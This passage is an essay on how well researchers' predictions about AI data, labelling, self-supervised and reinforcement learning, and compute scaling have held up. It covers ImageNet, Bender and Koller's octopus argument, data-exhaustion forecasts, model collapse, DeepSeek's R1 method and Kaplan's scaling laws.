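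Banko and Brill advised researchers to put more effort into enlarging annotated text collections and less into comparing methods on small ones. They estimated that having people check part-of-speech labels on a billion words would cost $15 million, and that better tools might cut this to $200,000. They were right about the value of scale, but the text that later transformed language processing was mostly unannotated.

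### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had just started at Princeton, made a similar bet on image data in 2007. Her previous data set had 9,000 images in 101 categories. She wanted one that covered every kind of object people commonly encounter, with categories taken from a large database of English words. According to Understanding AI, a mentor told her she had "taken this idea way too far" and advised her to grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it.

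Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that selecting and labelling the images with student helpers would take more than 18 years. Amazon's crowdsourcing service, Mechanical Turk, cut this to two years, with three people checking each picture. The finished dataset, ImageNet, had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Li presented it in 2009 at a conference that gave it a poster instead of a talk.

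To attract attention to ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li turned a smaller version with 1,000 categories into an annual contest. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 one. In 2012, Hinton's group at Toronto entered AlexNet, a convolutional network. The correct category was among its five best guesses for 85% of the pictures, 10 percentage points better than the 2011 winner.

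Li's colleagues had doubted that existing algorithms would benefit from so many images. The first two contests suggest they were right about those algorithms, but they wrongly assumed that the algorithms would stay the same. AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million weights, compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998, and it ran on graphics chips hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. A network of that size needed both the images and the chips, so ImageNet is only weak evidence that data matters more than the other ingredients. It better supports the claim that a test of one ingredient can fail because another is missing, since a forecaster scoring Li's bet in 2011 would have called it a loss.

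### Whether text can be enough

By 2020 language models were improving quickly as developers gave them more text, and researchers' debate shifted from the amount of data to the kind. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means, no matter how much text it processes. They define meaning as the relation between the text itself, which they call "form", and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate.

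They illustrated the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus manages small talk, because A accepts any coherent reply. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends something B used to say in reply to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, and the bear gets to A before she can find out why.

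Bender and Koller tried two prompts on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In the first, a character called Robinson, who has only sticks, asks a survivalist what to do about a bear. In the first five continuations, the survivalist's advice included punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store, and putting the sticks over his head to feel no fear. The second prompt was "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 continued it with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. Bender and Koller concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

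This last claim, about what is needed, can be clearly tested, and it was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had published results for GPT-3, a larger model that also learned only by predicting text. It answered 77% of two-digit additions correctly with no examples in the prompt, and all of them with a few.

Today's chatbots get the sum right, can suggest improvements to a catapult, and give sensible advice about the bear: don't run, look large, make noise, back away, and use the sticks only if it attacks. These successes are weaker evidence than GPT-3's arithmetic, because developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and often on images. Bender and Koller could reasonably count both as information beyond form. They also proposed a test in which a model trained on text and photographs, but never on the two paired, would say how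 many dogs in a picture were jumping. Models now answer such questions, but they learned from pictures paired with words, which Bender and Koller had accepted might work.

LeCun gave an even simpler example in a 2022 interview. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, even if it was "your GPT 5000". He compared the idea of learning such things from text to Cyc and similar projects.

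By 2023 GPT-4 could answer the question. Its training included images, but later models trained only on text, such as Meta's Llama 3, also answer it and can explain that friction carries the object along. LeCun was probably right that few people write this fact down. But people write about coffee spilling when someone bumps a table, about luggage on trolleys and about friction, and a model can combine these. His forecast failed because he assumed that a model could not infer a fact from text unless the text stated it.

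He still believes the larger claim. In 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly fifty times as much as a text collection that would take a person 170,000 years to read. The comparison is weaker than it looks because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while people write mostly what they think is worth recording. In an interview, Manyika and LeCun (2026), he said he had been surprised by how well simple prediction works for text, and that learning from video had proved much harder. Brown University (2026) reported that he still considers large language models essentially a dead end and wants systems that learn to predict the results of their own actions. The "dead end" claim has no date or task attached, so it can't be scored as the table example can.

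The successes also do not refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* defends their scenarios as "illustrative, not diagnostic", so that passing them would not show understanding. Bender and Koller's own paper supports this reading. They considered whether models trained on separate texts in two languages might one day translate as well as models trained on matched translations. They admitted that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but wrote that one could instead infer that accurate translation does not require understanding.

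The bear example leaves the same choice. Their argument was that form alone does not give a system meaning, and that a system without meaning will fail a sensitive enough test. If a text-only model passes, at least one of these steps is wrong, but the result doesn't show which. Someone who keeps the first step can conclude that useful advice does not require understanding. Someone who rejects it can cite Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that text-only models arrange colour words in a way that partly matches how people perceive the colours. The second step matters more to a forecaster because it was a prediction about what machines would be unable to do, and it has done badly as one.

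### When the text runs out

If more text keeps improving AI models, developers will eventually run out of it. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues tried to estimate when. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

The calculation compares a stock that grows slowly with consumption that grows fast. They put the stock of high-quality text (books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages) at about 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion, growing by 4–5% a year. The largest training set held about 2 trillion words in October 2022, and training sets were doubling every 16 months or so, which is growth of about 69% a year. Consumption catches up with the stock after t years, where

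2 × 1.69ᵗ = 9 × 1.045ᵗ, so t = ln(9/2) / ln(1.69/1.045) ≈ 3.1.

This simplified version gives a date of late 2025. Villalobos and colleagues used probability distributions and a second projection based on available compute. They concluded that, if trends continued, the stock would likely run out before 2026 and almost certainly before 2027. Doubling the stock to 18 trillion words would delay exhaustion by only 1.4 years.

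Data consumption grew faster than predicted. In April 2024 Meta reported training Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. At about 0.8 words per token, that is 12 trillion words. On the predicted trend, the largest training set would have been about 4.4 trillion words by then. The estimate of how much high-quality text exists was too low, since one company had already used more than the central estimate and developers went on to build larger training sets.

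Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* explains what went wrong. The 2022 estimate had assumed that about half of a good training set must come from curated sources such as books and papers, which are scarce. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, which raised the estimated stock about fivefold. Others found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which added another factor of two to five. The original range of 4.6 to 17 trillion words reflected uncertainty about how much good text there was, but not about what would count as good. The 2022 paper did list better filtering among the developments that could change its estimate.

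In June 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published a revised forecast, *Will we run out of data?* They estimated the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens and expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. According to Epoch AI, its 2022 paper had pointed to 2024, so a stock thirty times larger delayed the expected date by four years. The date also depends on how developers use their compute. Many train a smaller model on extra text because it is cheaper to run. If they do this moderately, the forecast date becomes 2027, or 2025 in an extreme case.

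At the end of 2026, the revised forecast is still unresolved. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest training sets that developers have disclosed. This is about an eighth of the estimated stock, and some of it was synthetic. The leading American companies keep their figures secret. Some insiders think the limit has already been reached. Elon Musk has claimed that AI has exhausted all human data for training, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this, though OpenMined has an interest in the answer because it builds tools for working with private data. Private messages and closed platforms hold a great deal of text. Epoch's researchers estimated that adding it would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half and seriously compromise privacy.

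The 2022 paper's authors gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040, though many people took the paper as a forecast that AI progress would soon stall. They were much more confident about when the stock of data would run out than about whether running out would matter, but so far the second forecast looks better.

### Training on model output

Models can write enormous amounts of text themselves. In 2024 OpenAI's systems reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, though this text may not be useful for training.

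Banko and Brill had run into a small version of the problem in 2001. They trained ten copies of a classifier on a million correctly labelled words and then let them label more text. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" started at 96.2%. It rose to 97.2% when they added examples on which all ten copies agreed, drawn from 100 million words, but fell to 95.9% when they drew from 500 million. When they accepted every label from the 500 million words, whether or not the copies agreed, accuracy dropped to 76%.

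In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published a much starker result in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The output deteriorated, and by the ninth generation a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this model collapse and warned that indiscriminate training on generated text causes irreversible defects.

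Part of the cause is sampling. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of the original text, and each generation learns only from a thousand words written by the one before. The word has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being missing from the first sample, and if it is missing, no later model can learn it. By the fifth generation, the chance that it has disappeared is about 73%. Common words survive, so the text becomes more and more uniform.

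This argument assumes that developers discard the text from all earlier generations each time they train a new one. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers have no reason to do this. In a simple mathematical model, they showed that if each generation's data replaces the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times the original after ten. If the new data is added to the old, the error after n generations is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the original, which never exceeds 1.65. Keeping the old data also prevented collapse in their experiments with language models and image generators. Shumailov's team had already found that keeping a tenth of the original text left only minor damage.

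The collapse forecast was therefore correct for the procedure tested, but popular versions, in which AI would get worse as its own output filled the web, have not come true. Synthetic data could still do some harm without causing collapse. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) cite studies in which models improved more slowly with scale when part of their data was synthetic.

Developers now routinely use synthetic data, and they filter it. Filtering is easiest when a program can check the output. For example, a developer can have a model attempt a mathematics problem many times and keep only the solutions that reach the right answer, or run generated code and discard whatever fails. These checks add information that the model's own output lacks, so the sampling argument does not apply to data filtered this way.

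Generated text has also become useful where no such check exists, mostly for getting more out of human writing. About 40% of the training text for Phi-4, a small model Microsoft released in 2024, was synthetic, and another 15% consisted of rewritten web pages. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested rewriting human-written texts while developing its Kimi K2 model. A model trained ten times on the original wording correctly answered about 24% of the questions on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 29% when it was trained once on each of ten different rewordings.

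## Predictions about labels, self-supervision and reward

Data takes much less work to collect when nobody has to label it. Li's team spent two years getting ImageNet labelled, while unlabelled text and photographs were already accumulating on the internet. Researchers have therefore argued for two decades about how much of the training signal must come from people, and how much can come from the data itself or from automatic rewards.

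### Training one layer at a time

From 2006 until about 2012, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun believed that deep networks needed a first phase of learning without labels, called unsupervised pre-training. In the talk abstract *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton wrote that deep networks had fallen out of favour because researchers had too few labels to train millions of weights and found it difficult to adjust the weights well. He wrote that pre-training could overcome both problems.

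Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, a lecture for the Turing Award they shared, describe how it works:

1. Train one layer to turn each picture into a set of numbers that contains enough information to rebuild the picture.
2. Train another layer to do the same with the output of the layer below, and repeat this for as many layers as the network needs.
3. Add a final layer that predicts the labels, and adjust all the weights together by backpropagation.

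The lower layers may learn a lot of detail unrelated to the labels, which is acceptable when computing is cheap and labels are expensive.

The belief had good evidence behind it. In 2009 two graduate students used a pre-trained network to slightly beat the best existing system on a standard speech test, and several leading speech groups became interested in neural networks again. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) noted that the best results on labelled tasks usually involved pre-training. As late as June 2012, Bengio's *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* advised that pre-training usually gave better results on new data than training with labels alone.

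By then, researchers had already found most of what would replace pre-training. Backpropagation multiplies the correction signal at each layer by the slope of the units' response. The S-shaped response that most networks used has a slope of at most 0.25, so ten layers can shrink the signal to about a millionth of its size (0.25¹⁰) unless large weights compensate. A rectified linear unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) investigated why training from random weights went so badly, and found that better-chosen starting weights helped a great deal. A year later, *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) reported that networks of rectified units could reach their best performance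 without pre-training if they had plenty of labels. AlexNet, trained on more than a million labelled pictures, won the 2012 ImageNet contest without pre-training.

In *Representation Learning*, a review they updated after the contest, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) concluded that pre-training probably acts as a prior, which matters less when labels are abundant. They also wondered why nobody had discovered this earlier. One plausible reason is that pre-training worked so well that researchers had no incentive to look for alternatives. Bengio, who had held the belief, was among those who refuted it, so the mistaken forecast was corrected quickly.

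*An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances* (Paine, Khorrami and colleagues, 2014) varied the proportion of labelled pictures and found that pre-training still helped when unlabelled pictures greatly outnumbered labelled ones, but hurt when they did not. Most tasks outside the contests had far more unlabelled data than labelled data. Three of deep learning's pioneers, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, acknowledged in a 2015 review for *Nature* that supervised learning had overshadowed unsupervised learning, but still expected the latter to become "far more important in the longer term". Sutskever called supervised learning the most successful part of machine learning "by far" in a 2015 interview, excerpted in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*. These statements are compatible, because Sutskever was describing the present and the *Nature* review made a prediction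 without a date.

### The gelato bet

Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, bet his colleague Jitendra Malik that by 23 September 2015 a method would match or beat a detector called R-CNN on the Pascal VOC test without using any extra human labels. The stake, quoted in Gupta's *Self-Supervision*, was one gelato with a scoop of chocolate and a scoop of vanilla.

In the Pascal VOC test, a program draws boxes around objects of 20 kinds, such as buses and sheep. The score, from 0 to 100, depends on finding the objects and avoiding false alarms. R-CNN, which Malik had helped design, scored 54.2 on the 2007 version. Its network had first learned to classify ImageNet's labelled pictures. A similar network trained only on Pascal's labelled pictures scored 40.7, so the ImageNet labels added 13.5 points.

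Efros tried to win the bet himself. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros cut two patches from a picture and trained a network to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They reasoned that it is much easier to place an ear relative to an eye if you recognise a cat. At first the network found a shortcut. Some lenses focus green light slightly differently from red and blue, which leaves faint colour fringes, and the network used these to locate each patch in the photograph. The researchers had to alter the colours to prevent this.

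After about four weeks of training on one graphics chip, their network scored 46.3 on Pascal. A preliminary run with a larger network scored 53.0, which was 1.2 points short of the target. R-CNN scored about 62 with the same larger network, so the gap between the two methods was about 9 points when they used the same network. Efros lost the bet, and the acknowledgements include thanks to Malik "for putting gelato on the line".

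The prediction's terms leave some doubt about when it came true. Detectors kept improving, which raised the scores of both networks trained with labels and those trained without them. The table compares results on the same Pascal test images.

| Result | Without extra labels | With ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, original network size | 46.3 | 54.2 |
| 2015, larger network | 53.0 | about 62 |
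| 2017, patch puzzle with a newer detector | 66.8 | 74.2 |
| 2019, Momentum Contrast | 74.9 | 74.4 |

By 2017 a network trained on the patch puzzle had easily passed R-CNN's original score of 54.2. But the question behind the bet was how much labels helped, and in a fair comparison they still added more than seven points. In May 2019 Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues mentioned the gelato bet in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* and wrote that after several years "this hope remains unfulfilled". Their self-supervised training had matched training with labels on Pascal detection, but they still found a significant gap in image classification.

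Six months later, *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, a method that beat training with labels on a broader set of tasks. MoCo takes two random crops of the same picture, changes their colours and uses a network to turn each crop into 128 numbers. Training makes the two sets of numbers more similar to each other and less similar to those of up to 65,536 crops of other pictures. To do well, the network has to represent what the two crops have in common, which is usually an object or a scene.

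MoCo beat pre-training with ImageNet labels on seven detection and segmentation tasks, including outlining objects, locating people's joints and labelling street scenes pixel by pixel. It did worse at labelling every pixel of pictures in the Pascal dataset (72.5 against 74.4). Its best results came from training on about a billion Instagram pictures. Researchers had gathered these through hashtags related to ImageNet's categories, so people had helped to choose the data even though the network was trained without labels.

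Efros was right about the direction, but his deadline was roughly four years too early. A Brier score treats this the same as a prediction that never comes true, because it depends only on what had happened by the deadline. The difference matters a lot when planning research. Unlabelled pictures collected from 2014 onwards would have been useful later, but a laboratory that stopped buying labels in September 2015 would have fallen behind.

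Neither man's side of the bet covered the captions people write for pictures online, which became another important source of signal. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and many later systems used it to process images. Learning from pictures alone has kept improving too. Meta's DINOv3, trained on 1.7 billion images in 2025, did better than caption-trained networks at tasks such as segmentation.

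### The cake and the cherry

In talks in 2016, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning was the bulk, supervised learning the icing, and reinforcement learning the cherry. He later replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised".

His argument was about how much information each kind of signal contains. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a label that picks one of N categories conveys at most log₂ N bits. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories that is about 10 bits a picture, so the labels for 1.3 million pictures contain at most about 1.6 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photograph. A reward for winning or losing a game conveys at most one bit, and it may come only after hundreds of moves. Each picture contains millions of bits, and predicting hidden parts of it gives a network something to learn from every region.

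DeepMind's researchers gave reward a much larger role. Their best-known successes, in Atari games, Go and chess, came from reinforcement learning. In the 2021 article *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward is sufficient to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. In their example, a squirrel that seeks food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and deal with rivals, so a single goal produces perception, memory, planning and social skill. They conjectured that a powerful enough reinforcement learner in a rich enough environment would acquire general intelligence in the same way.

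The article claims that reward is sufficient, but it gives no date and doesn't state or guarantee how much experience an agent would need. Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected that a single number represents several competing goals poorly. For a forecaster, not knowing the amount of experience is the bigger problem. LeCun's cake analogy is about efficiency, so he could accept that reward is enough in principle and still expect learning from reward alone to be hopelessly slow.

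Language models supported LeCun's ordering over the next few years. GPT-3 learned nearly everything it knew by predicting text. In 2022, OpenAI turned it into an assistant called InstructGPT by training it on example answers that people had written, and then using reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that had learned which answers people preferred. The three stages followed the order of LeCun's cake and roughly matched its proportions. For the largest model, OpenAI reported 3,640 units of compute for predicting text, about 5 for imitating the examples and 60 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning (the cherry) therefore used more compute than imitation (the icing), but only 1.6% as much as predicting text (the cake).

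The belief of 2006 was partly right after all. Bengio and colleagues write that pre-training no longer matters much for making deep networks trainable, but that its effect on how well they handle new examples "has proved to be very important". Andrew Ng, another early enthusiast, recalls in *Unsupervised Learning Ascendent* that his ideas about learning from unlabelled data improved performance only marginally at first and caught on about a decade later. LeCun and his co-authors correctly predicted that unlabelled data would come to dominate, but LeCun had expected the breakthrough to come mainly from images and video. It came from text, where a model chooses among a fixed set of possible next words instead of an endless variety of pictures.

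### How a reward produces longer reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI attributed the gain to reinforcement learning but gave few details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for a similar model, R1. Its core is simple:

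1. Give the model a problem with a known answer, and have it write several attempts, for example 16. Some randomness in the choice of words makes them differ.
2. Have a program compare each final answer with the known one, and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divide by the standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each of those gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.
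4. Adjust the weights so that the words in attempts with positive scores become more likely and the words in the others become less likely.
5. Repeat with many thousands of problems.

The model learns to reason at length without being told to. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps lets the model do more computation and look back at earlier results. Attempts that break a problem into parts or check the result are therefore right more often, and training makes those habits more common.

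Suppose a tenth of the model's attempts include a check, and those attempts are right 60% of the time, compared with 30% for the rest. If each round of training made the model imitate only its correct attempts, the odds of including a check would double every round. After five rounds they would rise from 1:9 to 32:9, so 78% of attempts would include a check. Real training shifts the odds in the same direction, but by much less each round.

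DeepSeek tested the method without human-written solutions in its R1-Zero model. During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its accuracy on the Olympiad qualifier rose from about 16% to 71%. Some of the extra length was useless. Zichen Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that DeepSeek's formula spread the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so a long wrong answer got a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

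These models also made it worthwhile to use more compute when answering. When o1 attempted each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, its score rose from 74% to 83%. A developer can therefore improve accuracy on a difficult question without training a new model.

Reasoning models complicate the cake analogy in two ways. The first is that reinforcement learning now uses much more compute than it did in 2022. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 chip-hours for R1's additional training, compared with 2.8 million for the model it started from. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart showing that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. The coding company Cursor said in February 2026 that its model Composer 1.5 used more compute after pre-training than during it.

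| Model | Date | Compute after pre-training, relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | about 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 5% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100%, reinforcement learning only |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | more than 10% |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | more than 100% |

The figures come from the developers, who do not all count the same things, and few companies publish any. They show a large increase but do not establish a typical share. In the most extreme cases, reinforcement learning now uses as much compute as self-supervised learning.

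The other complication is that researchers disagree about whether reward teaches a model anything new. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when both had hundreds of attempts, the originals solved at least as many. This suggests that training had mostly made the models more likely to solve problems they could already solve with enough attempts. Researchers at Nvidia replied that with much longer training, models solved some problems that the original had failed every time.

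This kind of reinforcement learning depends heavily on pre-training. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A network with random weights would essentially never write a correct proof by chance, so pre-training has to get the model to succeed at least sometimes. In this sense, LeCun's ordering still holds. His argument about bits was a worse guide to where the next gains would come from, since one bit about whether an answer is right can be more useful than thousands of bits about how people phrase things. In later talks he advised researchers to largely abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning, and that advice has held up less well than his cake analogy.

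### The end of pre-training, and Sutton's objection

In December 2024, three months after OpenAI previewed o1, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He said computing power was growing but data was not, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI, and named agents, synthetic data and compute used at answer time as possible successors to pre-training.

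Sutskever was right that much of the progress in the following year would come from reasoning models, but pre-training did not end. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pre-training and the training that follows it, and wrote that he saw "no walls in sight". Sutskever's remark had no deadline, and a defender could argue that pre-training "as we know it" has already changed, since developers now mix in synthetic text. He predicted well where developers would look next, but many people took his remark as a forecast that pre-training would stop being useful, and that forecast has failed so far.

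Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Many people had treated language models as the best example of *The Bitter Lesson* because they improve with more computation. Sutton said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He argued that they learn what a person would say, but have no goal in the world and no way to be surprised by what happens next. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another case of researchers relying on human knowledge for too long.

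Patel disagreed in an essay after the interview, arguing that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other because imitating people gets a model to the point where it can earn its first rewards. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, questioned Sutton's comparison with animals. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, which is too soon to have learned how by trial and reward. Evolution supplied the starting point, and Karpathy described pre-training as a crude substitute for evolution.

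Both replies explain why human text is useful now, but Sutton's claim is about the future. His best precedent is Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from human games in 2016, and the next year a successor that learned only by playing against itself beat it 100 games to none. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself within days. R1-Zero, the closest equivalent in language, did without human solutions but still started from a model already trained on trillions of words. Nobody has yet built a general assistant from reward alone. Silver, lead author of *Reward is enough*, left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to try to build powerful AI mainly through reinforcement learning.

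## Predictions about compute and scale

AI researchers have argued since the 1950s about whether they mainly lacked computing power or ideas. Counting word triples, training on a million photographs and rewarding correct proofs all became possible only once computers could do the arithmetic.

### Raw power or better ideas

In the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, John McCarthy and his co-authors wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that made full use of it (quoted by Brooks).

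Hans Moravec, a graduate student in McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford, came to the opposite view. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, compared human vision with a PDP-10, a typical computer at AI laboratories:

1. The eye delivers about ten images a second, each with a million points, and the brain applies about a thousand simple operations to each image, such as finding edges. That makes 10,000 operations a second.
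2. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation on an image of that size.
3. The computer was therefore 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this to about 100,000, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

A separate estimate for the whole brain, based on 40 billion neurons that could each switch on or off a thousand times a second, put the gap at a factor of about a million. Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so that in 1986 a million dollars would buy enough power for human-level intelligence. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," comparing AI to aviation, where engineers refined their wings after they had strong enough engines.

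McCarthy (1976) replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the power, and thought existing computers, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence. He also pointed out that, on Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could do everything the brain does with one image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. McCarthy argued that Moravec, who had already used several times that much computer time, should have been able to demonstrate a slow brute-force solution to vision if one existed.

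This was a good objection, because nobody knew which thousand operations to apply. Networks later learned them from examples, but learning takes millions of images instead of one. A shortage of compute therefore matters much more for finding a program than for running it, and neither man estimated how much compute finding one would take. Moravec came closer, because he argued that faster machines would let researchers test schemes that had needed too much compute to try.

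McCarthy and Moravec held their positions for decades. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". In lecture slides from about the same time, he asked whether a thousandfold increase in speed, more axioms in Cyc or bigger neural networks would produce human-level AI, and answered "No." In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec accepted that existing hardware might be enough for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data a second.

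Moravec's 1986 date was badly wrong. He estimated that a PDP-10 carried out about a million instructions a second (1 MIPS), so he was predicting a million MIPS for a million dollars. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) put the fastest supercomputers at a few million MIPS for tens of millions of dollars, which was still about ten times too expensive. He had also raised the target to 100 million MIPS for matching the brain, which was 100,000 times his estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina. He expected computers costing about $1,000 to reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

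Moravec's 1998 forecast has held up well. By 2025, a graphics card costing between one and two thousand dollars could do about 100 trillion simple calculations a second, or roughly 100 million MIPS. Moravec also predicted that big computers "at the factory" would learn from large training sets, and that manufacturers would copy the results into many smaller machines. Supercomputers passed 100 million MIPS in about 2005, but no human-level program appeared, so computing power alone was not enough. He had expected this delay because he thought AI researchers would have to wait until such power was cheap.

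Nobody can refute McCarthy's claim about old computers, because the right program might exist but not have been found. A PDP-10 would need about ten billion years to do the arithmetic that went into training GPT-3, and no known method would let it achieve anything comparable. His "no" to bigger neural networks looks like a poor answer now, though today's networks do depend on ideas that came later, such as the transformer. He was more specific about the board game Go. In 2007 he called the weakness of Go programs "scandalous" and suggested that a player has to divide the board into parts and analyse each one. Nine years later AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players using search and networks that took in the whole board, without being programmed to divide it.

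McCarthy's best forecast was his concession, in his 1976 comments, that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" in computing power. He was also right that the methods of 1976 would not have been enough, however fast the computer.

### Scaling laws

Moravec's estimates relied on an analogy with the brain. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu offered measurements instead. They trained networks of many sizes on larger and larger portions of the data for four tasks, and fitted a scaling law with one more term than the simplest version:

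ε = α × m⁻ᵝ + γ,

where ε is the error on new examples, m is the number of training examples, and α and β set the height and steepness of the curve. The extra term, γ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for example because some recordings are unintelligible. They found values of β between about 0.07 and 0.35, while theory had suggested 0.5 or more. At 0.35, halving the part of the error that data can remove takes about 7 times the data. At 0.07, which is close to their result for language modelling, it takes about 20,000 times.

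Researchers usually measure a language model's error by its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 50% gives 0.69 and one of 10% gives 2.30. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over a long text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

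In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published three formulas for this loss:

- L = (N₀/N)^0.076, when only the size of the model limits it
- L = (D₀/D)^0.095, when only the amount of text limits it
- L = (C₀/C)^0.050, when only compute limits it and the developer divides it well between size and text

L is the loss, N is the number of weights (excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers), D is the number of training tokens and C is the number of operations used in training. N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants. The formula for compute implies that using ten times as many operations multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an 11% reduction. The fits held across many orders of magnitude. The network's proportions, such as its depth and width, could vary widely with little effect on the loss.

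These formulas have no equivalent of γ, so they predict a loss of zero for an infinitely large model, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan's team also noticed that the formulas contradicted one another at around a trillion weights, and expected the trends to break down by that size.

### Chinchilla and the size of the best model

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about C = 6 × N × D operations, because each weight takes part in about two operations to process a token and four more to calculate how the weights should change. If N doubles, D has to halve.

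Kaplan's team concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow as roughly C^0.5. Suppose a developer gets 100 times more compute:

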